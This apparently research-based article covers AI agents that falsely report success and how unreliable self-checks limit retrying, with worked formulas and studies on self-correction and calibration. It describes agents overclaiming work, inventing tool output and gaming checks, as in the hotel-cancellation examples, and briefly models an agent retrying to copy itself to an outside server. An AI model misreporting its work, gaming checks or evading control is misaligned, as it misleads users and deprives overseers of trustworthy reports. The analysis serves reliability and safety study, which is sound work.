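# AI agents that falsely report success, and what this does to their ability to retry

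## What retrying requires and what counts as a false report

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a connection to a company's database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals and adapt as it works through tasks with uncertain outcomes, with little or no human oversight. Unlike a chatbot, which waits after each answer, an agent keeps calling tools and reading their results until it decides to stop. It then usually writes a short report for whoever set the task. The transcript of a run records everything the agent wrote, every tool call it made and every result it received.

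A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent may complete a task on one run and fail at it on the next. An attempt is one try at the task, from the instruction to the agent's decision to stop. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this a "trial". The per-attempt success rate, *p*, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

A low *p* can be good enough if the agent can retry. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a better than 99% chance in fifty. Evaluators call the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@k. Anthropic contrasts it with pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed, which shrinks as *k* grows and matters more for a customer-service agent that has to get it right every time. But a high pass@k helps only if somebody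 picks out the attempt that worked. The grader does this in a benchmark, but an agent working alone has to do it itself, by trying again after each failure and stopping after a success.

Retrying also requires a task on which the agent sometimes succeeds. The organisation METR reports the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this success rate is an average over tasks the agent always completes, tasks it never completes and tasks it sometimes completes. More attempts help only with the last group.

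A success signal is any information available to an agent during its work that shows whether the task is done. The best kind is an oracle, a signal from outside the agent that is always right, such as a proof checker or a complete suite of tests. Without an oracle, the agent relies on a self-check, its own judgment of whether the attempt succeeded. This is still a self-check when the agent runs some tests, because the agent chose the tests and interprets the results.

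### One cancellation, three responses

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel room and goes to bed. The agent finds the booking on the hotel's website and clicks "Cancel". The website is unreliable, and some clicks don't reach the server.

In the easy case, the site shows the words "Booking 20817 cancelled" only when the hotel's database has changed. The page is then an oracle, and the agent can keep clicking until the words appear. A short script could make this decision, since the self-check only has to copy the signal. Even if nine in ten clicks fail, the agent can still cancel the room by retrying.

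The condition about the database matters because real confirmation pages sometimes appear when no transaction has gone through. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by announcing "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use web browsers, applies the same rule to purchases by looking for the order in the shop's records.

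Now suppose the page reads "Thank you, we have received your request." The room may be cancelled, a clerk may look at the request on Monday, or the site may print the same line for requests it later rejects. The agent has to interpret the message to decide whether to retry, and it can go wrong in two ways. It may mistake a failure for a success and stop, in which case the user pays for the room. Or it may mistake a success for a failure and try again. A second cancellation may do no harm, and an error such as "no such booking" would be evidence that the first one worked. But the second attempt could also cancel another stay under the same name. If the task were a purchase, it would buy a second item.

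A better option is for the agent to check the list of current bookings. This takes a few steps, but it makes the ambiguous case nearly as clear as the easy one. What people call an agent "checking its work" is in large part this search for a clearer signal, and it includes deciding whether to search at all.

In the hardest case, the screen does not change or the connection times out, so the agent gets no response from the site. It has only its own record of clicking the right button, which is the same whether or not the click reached the server. If there is no bookings list or email to check, the agent cannot work out which happened by reasoning more carefully. It can follow a rule fixed in advance, such as clicking five times and then stopping, or it can tell the user that it could not confirm the cancellation. Telling the user lets them decide what to do next, such as phoning the hotel.

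*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a milder version of this situation. Its agents move through simulated houses, see only camera images, get no message confirming that an action worked, and must end each task with a report. The test scores the state of the house separately from the report. If the task is to turn on a lamp, an agent may never get it on. It may turn the lamp on, fail to recognise that the task is over, and wander off. Or it may report success while the lamp is still off. An ordinary pass-or-fail score does not distinguish these cases, although they need different fixes. Only the agent that wandered off did the task, and a higher *p* would not fix its problem.

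Software work falls into all three cases, depending on what the programmer supplies. Anthropic writes in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that Claude stops when the work "looks done", and that without a check it can run, it has no other signal. The user then has to check the work. If the programmer supplies a test suite, the agent can run the tests, read the results and keep working until they pass. A programmer can also keep the agent from deciding on its own when to stop. One setting runs a script each time the agent tries to finish and blocks it until the script passes, though the software lets the agent stop after eight blocks in a row. Another has a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent isn't grading itself, but the second model's verdict is still a judgment and not an oracle.

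How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who or what can check its work. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) says that tasks where reliability is critical and verification is poor may need success rates of 98% or more to be worth automating. A 10% success rate might be enough if attempts are cheap and an oracle can identify the ones that succeeded.

### Faults that pass for one another

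Complaints that agents "lie about being finished" cover at least five different faults. They can occur together, but establishing each one requires different evidence, and they do not all damage retrying in the same way.

A false success is a failed attempt that the agent reports as completed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term for cases such as an airline agent announcing a refund that the database has no record of. To find a false success, someone has to compare the agent's report with the actual state of the world after the attempt. In an honest failure, the agent admits that it could not finish or hands the case to a human. Both score zero on a benchmark, but only an honest failure lets a user, or a program running the agent, see that another attempt is needed.

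An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Suppose the user had also asked the agent to read the refund terms before cancelling. The agent cancels the room without opening the terms, then reports that it checked them and cancelled the booking. The claim about the terms is untrue, but this is not a false success because the room was cancelled. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming by the transcript so that an investigator can establish it without guessing at intent or judging the quality of the delivered work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also separates the report from the result, since an agent can accurately describe a task it didn't finish or misdescribe one it did.

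Invented output is content that the agent presents as coming from a tool or a source when neither produced it. If the agent gives the user cancellation number CX-4471, and no such number appears anywhere in the transcript, it has invented output. An overclaim often comes with it, since the agent may also say that it received the number from the hotel. An overclaim misstates what the agent did, while invented output is false evidence of what a tool or source returned. Invented output is especially a problem for retrying because a second agent that takes over the next morning and finds CX-4471 in the notes has what looks like clear evidence of success, so it doesn't try again.

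An agent misreads an environment signal when it draws the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence, such as taking "we have received your request" to mean that the room has been cancelled. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that ran a formatting tool, kept only a summary line ("Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.") and reported that everything was clean. The line showed that the tool had run, but not that it had found no errors, and a later check found one. A misreading of this kind is an error, and a false success is an outcome it can lead to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which sorts users' complaints about agents, makes a related distinction between misrepresenting one's own actions and misrepresenting the state of the environment.

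An overconfident agent assigns too high a probability to success, which need not involve any false statement. For example, it might put a 95% chance on the room being cancelled when, across many such nights, the room turns out to be cancelled 60% of the time. Detecting this takes a long run of estimates and outcomes, because an event with a 95% chance sometimes fails to happen. An overconfident agent accepts too many failures if it stops whenever its estimate passes a fixed threshold. But if its estimates are reliably higher after successes than after failures, the operator can raise the threshold and the agent can retry quite well. An agent that gives the same estimate after both cannot retry well at any threshold, even if that estimate is right on average.

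All five differ from cheating, in which the agent satisfies a check without doing the task. Suppose the hotel's overnight test searches the booking record for the word "cancelled", and the agent types that word into the notes field. The test passes, but the guest still has a room. In a false success, by contrast, a check of the end state would fail if anyone ran one. An overclaim is a fault in the report, whereas a cheating agent can report accurately what it did. A misread signal is a mistake about the evidence, which cheating doesn't require, since the agent may know that the room is still booked. Overconfidence is a poor estimate rather than an action. Invented output comes closest to cheating, because making up a cancellation number is also cheating if the only check is a program that searches the agent's message for one.

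Advani also distinguishes false reports of success from what Cao and colleagues (2026) call corrupt success, in which the agent reaches the right end state by a forbidden route. For instance, it might cancel the room without verifying identity as the hotel's policy requires. The task is done, so the check is right to pass it, even though the agent broke the policy.

None of these definitions settles whether an agent that makes a false report is mistaken or is misrepresenting its evidence, which is a separate dispute.

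### Needing to succeed only once

The self-check also matters in arguments about AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The report lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans among the abilities that could lead to it. The usual argument is that a low success rate on such tasks offers little reassurance, because an unsupervised agent can keep trying. If an agent has one chance in a thousand of copying itself to an outside server, it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

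The arithmetic is right, but it is the pass@k calculation without the grader that checks each attempt. An agent that mistakes a failed copy for a working one stops early, while one that does not recognise a working copy keeps trying, and each needless attempt gives somebody another chance to notice. A poor self-check therefore changes the chance that the agent stops. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats the problem as a race between that chance and the chance of an action beyond the agent's permitted limits, which builds up over successive attempts.

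How much this weakness improves safety depends on the task. An agent trying stolen passwords can tell whether each one opens the account, so it can keep trying until one works. An agent carrying out a months-long plan to win an official's trust gets little clear feedback until late. A human accomplice could also check the agent's results for it. In ordinary work, the weakness doesn't improve safety, because a supervisor who relies on the agent's reports also takes on the errors in them.

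The first question is how much an unreliable self-check hurts an agent that is free to retry. The answer depends on *p* and on how often the check accepts failures and successes, and extra attempts do not always make up for the harm. The second question is whether newer models have a better self-check, especially reasoning models, whose training leads them to write out a long chain of thought before they answer or act. A rising *p* does not settle this, because an agent could fail far less often than its predecessors and still report success when it does fail.

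## How far retrying can go when the agent's own check is unreliable

An agent with an oracle fails at a task only if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This climbs towards 1 for any *p* above zero. At *p* = 0.3, ten attempts give 97%.

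Without an oracle, the outcome also depends on two numbers that describe the self-check. The true acceptance rate, *t*, is the chance that the self-check accepts an attempt that succeeded. The false acceptance rate, *f*, is the chance that it accepts an attempt that failed. Suppose the agent retries until its check accepts, and *p*, *t* and *f* stay the same from one attempt to the next. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways:

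- the attempt succeeds and the check accepts it, with probability *pt*;
- the attempt fails and the check accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − *p*)*f*;
- the check rejects the attempt, rightly or wrongly, and the agent starts again.

A rejection puts the agent back where it was, so it affects how long the process lasts but not how it is likely to end. The chance that the agent ends up right is therefore the share of acceptances that are correct:

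*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The ceiling does not depend on how many attempts the agent is allowed. Whether the limit is a hundred or a million, the agent will almost certainly stop long before reaching it. On average it makes 1 / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) attempts.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of ending up right are

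*p* / (1 − *p*) × *t* / *f*

So retrying multiplies the odds of success by a total of *t*/*f*, however many attempts the agent makes. A check that accepts everything has *t* = *f* = 1, so the agent's chance of success stays at *p*. A check that accepts half of all attempts at random also leaves it at *p*, but takes twice as many attempts on average. If a check accepts failures more readily than successes, retrying does worse than a single attempt.

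The table takes an agent with *p* = 0.3. In the three middle rows its check accepts 90% of successes.

| Check | *t*/*f* | Right in the end, no limit on attempts | Average number of attempts | Right within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| *f* = 0.7 | 1.3 | 36% | 1.3 | 36% |
| *f* = 0.1 | 9 | 79% | 2.9 | 78% |
| *f* = 0.01 | 90 | 97% | 3.6 | 94% |
| Oracle | no limit | 100% | 3.3 | 97% |

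The last column needs the version of the formula with a budget. Write *s* for the chance that the check accepts an attempt, *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Within *k* attempts, the agent ends up right with probability

(*pt* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this and several extensions. The probability that the agent uses up its budget without accepting anything is (1 − *s*)^*k*. This is an honest failure if the agent reports it, and the remaining failures are false successes. Iyengar also shows that false acceptances can lower the chance of success by at most *k* times *f*, so a mediocre check is nearly as good as an oracle when the agent makes only a few attempts, and the difference shows up when it needs many.

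An unreliable check limits how much retrying helps agents with a low chance of success per attempt (*p*), which have the most to gain from it. The agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying itself to an outside server has a 63% chance of succeeding within a thousand attempts only if it has a perfect check. If its check accepts 90% of successes (*t* = 0.9) and 10% of failures (*f* = 0.1), it stops after about ten attempts on average, and it has a working copy less than 1% of the time. To be right at least half the time when it stops, it would need an *f* below about 0.09%.

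Frequent checking does not guarantee a good *t*/*f* ratio. The command-line agents in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) almost always checked their work, but many wrong results still passed. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a check on simulated retail tasks rejected 61% of failed runs and 17% of correct ones. That makes *t*/*f* about 2.1 (83% / 39%), which would raise an agent's success rate from 30% to about 47%.

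### When some tasks are beyond the agent

So far every task has had the same *p*, but real tasks differ, and very different mixtures can average 0.3. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance per attempt on half of its tasks and no chance on the other half, with *t* still 0.9 and *f* still 0.1. On the feasible half, the agent is right 93% of the time. On the impossible half, an agent that retries until it accepts will eventually accept a failed attempt. Overall it is right about 47% of the time, compared with 79% when every task had *p* = 0.3.

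An oracle could not raise success above 50% either. But it would never accept an attempt at an impossible task, so the agent would keep failing until it gave up, and the user could find out that the task had failed. With the fallible check, every impossible task ends in false success.

If the agent gives up after its check rejects three attempts, false successes fall from 53% to 17% of all tasks, and the agent still succeeds at 43%. In the other 40%, it reports that it failed. The limit works because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is impossible. After three, that probability has risen from 50% to 91%. A real success is nearly four times as likely as a false one on the first attempt, but on the fourth, a false success is about twice as likely as a real one.

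Iyengar's analysis of 128 mathematics problems shows a mixture like this. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem 27% of the time. If the problems were equally hard, ten tries with an oracle would solve 96% of them. With the measured solve rate for each problem, the expected figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. Switching to another model is of limited help, since Gemma-7B, from a different developer, tends to fail on the same problems. The two models' solve rates have a correlation of 0.80.

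If an agent misunderstands a task the same way in every attempt, the effect is the same as if the task were impossible. Suppose the hotel guest has two bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, believing it is the one the user meant. It sees a genuine confirmation and stops. If the confirmation had not appeared, it would have tried to cancel the same booking again. So *p* is zero for this agent, even though another agent might find the task easy.

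A misunderstood task is also worse than an ordinary impossible one in one respect, because the misunderstanding affects the check as well as the work. The agent checks the result against its own idea of the task and finds that they match. So *f* may be close to 1, and the agent accepts its first attempt. If the impossible half of the mixture consists of tasks like this, the agent is still right 47% of the time with unlimited attempts, but a limit of three attempts no longer reduces false successes, which stay at 53%.

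An agent is more likely to repeat a misunderstanding if it retries in the same session, where it can still see its earlier notes. In a fresh run, it may read the instruction differently, and the misunderstanding is then just one of the ordinary ways an attempt can fail.

Those notes can also help, because an agent that learns why an attempt failed may have a higher *p* next time. The formula leaves this out. But *Bounded Loops* (2026) points to the danger that the agent gets better at satisfying its check rather than at the task. With a constant *f*, the chance that a check passes at least one of *m* failed attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*, or 65% for ten attempts at *f* = 0.1. If *f* rises as the agent learns what passes the check, the chance is higher.

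### Producing a right answer and picking it out

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared how often models produce a correct answer with how often that answer can be picked out from the rest. They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now several generations old. On mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems within 100 samples and to 98.44% within 10,000. The researchers then tried to choose one answer per problem without looking at the solution, using the most common answer, the answer a separate scoring model rated highest, or a vote weighted by those ratings. Over the same increase in samples, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly.

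The team read 105 of the written solutions that reached correct answers to school-level word problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. The correct answers were therefore rarely lucky guesses, and a better checker could have recognised them by their reasoning.

Extra attempts helped when tests chose among them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an agent built on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. However, the 56% result used the benchmark's own grading tests, in place of the agent's self-check, to pick out the successful attempt. Even those tests were unreliable for 11.3% of the problems, giving different verdicts on the same code from run to run.

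Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used different tests to check programs and to grade them. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks that each have an original version and an extended version with many more tests. The original tests served as the check, and the extended tests determined whether an accepted program was really correct. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

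For each model, the researchers took at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, and measured what share of the accepted programs were correct. That share, averaged over tasks, is a direct measurement of the ceiling in the formula. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of them, the ceiling was below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no amount of retrying against those tests could have closed the gap.

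Iyengar measured *f* for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The stronger models' failures were harder to catch, presumably because their wrong programs were closer to right. GPT-4o's accepted programs were still more reliable because it wrote so few wrong ones that *p*/(1 − *p*) rose by more than *t*/*f* fell. A more capable agent can therefore produce fewer false successes overall, even though a larger share of its failures end in one.

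Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a false success does damage. They scored a correct program as +1, no accepted program as 0, and an accepted wrong program as a loss of 0 to 8, and they ignored computing time. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough loss, the best limit was zero attempts. The best limit is low because, as in the mixed example, the model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, and later attempts go to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

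A simple mathematical model in the paper's appendix, with numbers fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, shows when another attempt is worthwhile. Each attempt has an 87% chance of producing a correct program on easy tasks and a 13% chance on hard ones, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. An attempt at a hard task therefore yields a correct accepted program 13% of the time and a wrong accepted one about 22% of the time. Trying again is worthwhile only if the harm from a false success is less than about 0.6 times the value of a correct program. In general, another attempt is worthwhile when the odds that an accepted program is correct, for that kind of task, exceed the ratio of that harm to that value.

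The returns from retrying fall faster for some models than for others. The share of false acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for Code Llama, which could therefore make more attempts when a false acceptance did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also used tests written by people, and left open what happens when a model writes its own, as an agent checking its own work usually does.

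### Stricter checks

The formula treats *t* and *f* as fixed, but many checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the lowest score to accept. Raising this threshold lowers *f*, but it also lowers *t*, so the agent needs more attempts. Plotting *t* against *f* for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ceiling with unlimited attempts depends on *t*/*f* at the strictest end of this curve, where the check accepts almost nothing. The gains from the first few extra attempts depend on the other end, where the check accepts almost everything.

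These two ends can differ, so early gains cannot be used to predict the highest accuracy that retrying can reach. Dorner and colleagues proved that the same early results can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfect accuracy. They saw a mild version of this with real models. When two graders of different sizes scored a small model's answers to school-level mathematics problems, they gave the same accuracy with few attempts but different accuracy with many. A developer who doubles the number of retries and sees a good improvement has therefore learned little about what the next doubling will do.

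The strict end also matters when evidence is scarce. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves a limit on any check that uses only what the agent can see: *t* − *f* cannot exceed the largest difference between success and failure in the probability of anything the agent could observe. If the connection times out whether or not the hotel received the request, that difference is zero, so *t* equals *f* and retrying leaves the agent at *p*.

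But the limit applies to the difference between *t* and *f*, while retrying depends on their ratio. Suppose the hotel sends a confirmation email after one in twenty successful cancellations and never after a failed one. The evidence is poor as measured by the difference, which is only 0.05. But an agent that stops only when the email arrives has *t* = 0.05 and *f* = 0, so if it can start afresh each time, it will eventually stop with the booking cancelled. At *p* = 0.3, this takes 67 attempts on average. If attempts use few resources and do no harm, retrying can therefore work with evidence that is rare but unmistakable, even when it would fail with evidence that is common but ambiguous.

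Another way to be strict is to run the same check several times and accept only if every run passes. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses this policy. If the runs err independently, requiring two passes squares the ratio. In the example with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the ratio rises from 9 to 81, the ceiling from 79% to 97%, and the average number of attempts from three to four.

Separate checks often make the same mistakes, though. Iyengar had eight language models grade answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine gradings instead of relying on one changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the graders' errors overlapped less, the same change added between 1.2 and 4.8 points. A second check is useful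 to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first, so an agent is unlikely to gain much by asking itself the same question again.

### What rejections cost

Fallible checks are often defended on the grounds that false rejections only waste computing time, since the agent can always produce another correct attempt. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) offers some support for this. The study replays stored answers to mathematics and programming problems that models solved between 1% and 9% of the time, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. It compares taking the unsolved problems in turn with favouring those that a related model had solved before. With a perfect check, favouring them solved 3 to 12 percentage points more of the problems. This advantage almost fully remained when the check rejected 20% of correct answers. It disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong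 answers, because most of the hopeless problems then had a wrong answer accepted and were removed from the pool.

This measures the benefit of distributing attempts well rather than the benefit of retrying itself, but the asymmetry is what the formula predicts. Since *t* cannot exceed 1, raising it from 0.9 can improve the odds by at most a ninth, while cutting *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 improves them tenfold.

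Still, false rejections make the agent less likely to end up right unless *f* is zero, because each rejected success leads to another attempt and another chance to accept a failure. If *t* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example with *f* = 0.1, the agent ends up right 68% of the time instead of 79%. Halving *t* reduces the odds of ending up right as much as doubling *f* does.

Rejecting correct work does more harm when the agent has no attempts left. Iyengar reports a case in which a language model judged software agents' repairs and filtered out those it rejected before submission. With one attempt per fault, the filter lowered the share of faults repaired from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct repairs and the agents could not try again. A lenient filter worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

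Rejecting a correct result can also lead the agent to break it. In *Vestrum* (2026), a system that re-examined every finished answer on one memory test rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. Revising a rejected result is different from making a fresh attempt, and it may lose a success that accepting the result would have kept.

### Agreement instead of a check

For some tasks, an agent can make many attempts and choose the most common answer instead of checking each one. This kind of voting can far exceed the ceiling. Suppose the right answer comes up 30% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost always be the most common. On the mathematics problems from Brown and colleagues' study, voting raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from an average of 27% to about 43%, according to Iyengar.

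Majority voting over repeated attempts fails when the agent keeps misunderstanding the task in the same way, just as a self-check does. If the most common answer is a wrong one that comes up 40% of the time, more votes only make it more certain to win. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, and two correct repairs to the same software may have hardly a line in common. An agent whose task is to act can't cancel a booking twenty times and take the majority. It could vote on which booking to cancel before it acts, but not on whether the cancellation went through.

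### Actions that cannot be undone

In most of the experiments above, an attempt is a piece of text or code that can be thrown away, so every attempt starts from the same state, as the formula assumes. An agent acting on the world changes that state as it works, so its next attempt may start from a different one.

Sometimes that helps the agent. If the first click cancelled the room and the agent clicks again by mistake, the room stays cancelled, so the end state is right even if the agent later stops for a bad reason. False rejections then don't reduce accuracy, and the ceiling in the example with *f* = 0.1 rises from 79% to 81%.

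With purchases, however, retrying after a success the agent failed to recognize buys the item again. At *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, an agent that retries until it accepts makes about nine surplus purchases per hundred tasks. Under the strict policy of waiting for a confirmation email that follows only one success in twenty, the agent buys twenty of the item on average.

Failed attempts can do more lasting damage, for instance by deleting the only copy of a file or locking an account. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt makes the task impossible from then on, and assume that the agent can undo a success it wrongly rejects. Some of the rejected failures now end the matter, and the chance of ending up right becomes

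*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*d*)

With *d* = 0.2 and the same numbers as before, this is 58% instead of 79%. An oracle would raise it only to 68%, because it can detect the damage but not repair it.

Restoring the starting position would bring the original formula back, but this is often difficult. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on verifying the work of agents that operate graphical software, notes that saved copies of a whole machine are slow to restore and take up a lot of storage, and that replaying an agent's actions does not reliably reproduce the same state. The paper proposes repeating the check instead of the task. The checking agent may open files and pages but may not change them, so it can inspect the same end state several times.

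## Experiments on whether agents can tell that they have failed

How much an agent gains by retrying depends on *t* and *f*, so their values in real agents matter. Early work on self-correction mostly assumed that models could check their own work well. In 2023, several research groups reported large gains from methods in which a language model criticises its own output and then improves it. Later experiments traced part of those gains to outside help.

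### Self-correction with and without the answers

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. This worked well on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first drafts about three times as often as the reverse. On school-level mathematics problems, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's did not change, because the models could not find their errors. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although it solved only about 75% of the problems, so it must have accepted at least about three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source pointed out which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5%.

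*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that, after a failed attempt, writes a short note on what went wrong, keeps it in memory and tries again. On question answering, the benchmark's own grader told the agent whether each answer was right, so it didn't have to check itself. On programming, the agent wrote up to six tests and stopped when its program passed them. With GPT-4, this raised the score on HumanEval from 80% to 91% but lowered it on MBPP from 80% to 77%. The agent's tests were less reliable on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

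The team also ran the agent without tests. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, the agent scored 60% with a single attempt, 68% with both tests and notes, and 52% with notes but no tests. Without tests, it could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and broke working code.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared self-correction with and without the correct answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

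| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, factual questions | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, factual questions | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

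The answer key can't lower a score, because it stops the model from changing a right answer. The common-sense test is multiple choice, so telling the model that its answer is wrong also rules out an option. Without the key, every score fell. GPT-3.5's score fell most on the common-sense test, where the wrong options often look relevant and a request to review the answer may push the model towards one of them. The researchers tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none raised a score.

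They also questioned one of the gains reported in *Self-Refine*, on a task that asks for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. When they stated that requirement clearly in the first instruction, the model's first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain had come partly from feedback that contained instructions missing from the first prompt.

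These results are for older models that could only reread their answers. Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. *AhaPro* (2026) cites one such method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns. It also cites evidence that models correct mistakes better when told where the mistake is. Reasoning models also revise in their chain of thought before giving a first answer, so asking one to look again tests an additional review, as *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out. Unlike a model answering a quiz, an agent can also gather new evidence about its work.

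### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well agents predict success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate agents built on the same model estimated the probability of success. One saw only the task and the existing code. Another saw the record of the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters done. A third saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). A fourth also saw the patch but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

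| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

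AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly less well after seeing the patch than before work began. These figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70, and none of the differences between "before" and "after" is statistically significant, though the models' overconfidence is much clearer.

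Seeing a patch could make an agent's judgment worse, as in one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, one agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal setting, which it had no way to look up. Another agent estimated 82% after seeing a patch that looked sensible, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard.

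The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but the drop did little to distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Claude's mean estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. It fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed. Only Gemini became better at separating successes from failures, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

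The researchers also checked whether the agents favoured their own model's work. On a sample of 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 percentage points and Gemini by 19. The judges were overconfident in every pairing, so a judge from another developer would not have solved the problem.

### Calibration and discrimination

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which is how closely an agent's estimates of its chance of success match its actual success rate. AUROC measures a separate property called discrimination, the agent's ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures.

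GPT's estimates could be well calibrated and still separate successes from failures poorly. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled them using the known outcomes, which cut the average gap between estimate and success rate from 0.42 to 0.01. The rescaling kept the estimates in the same order, so it could not improve AUROC. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68, but its worst calibration.

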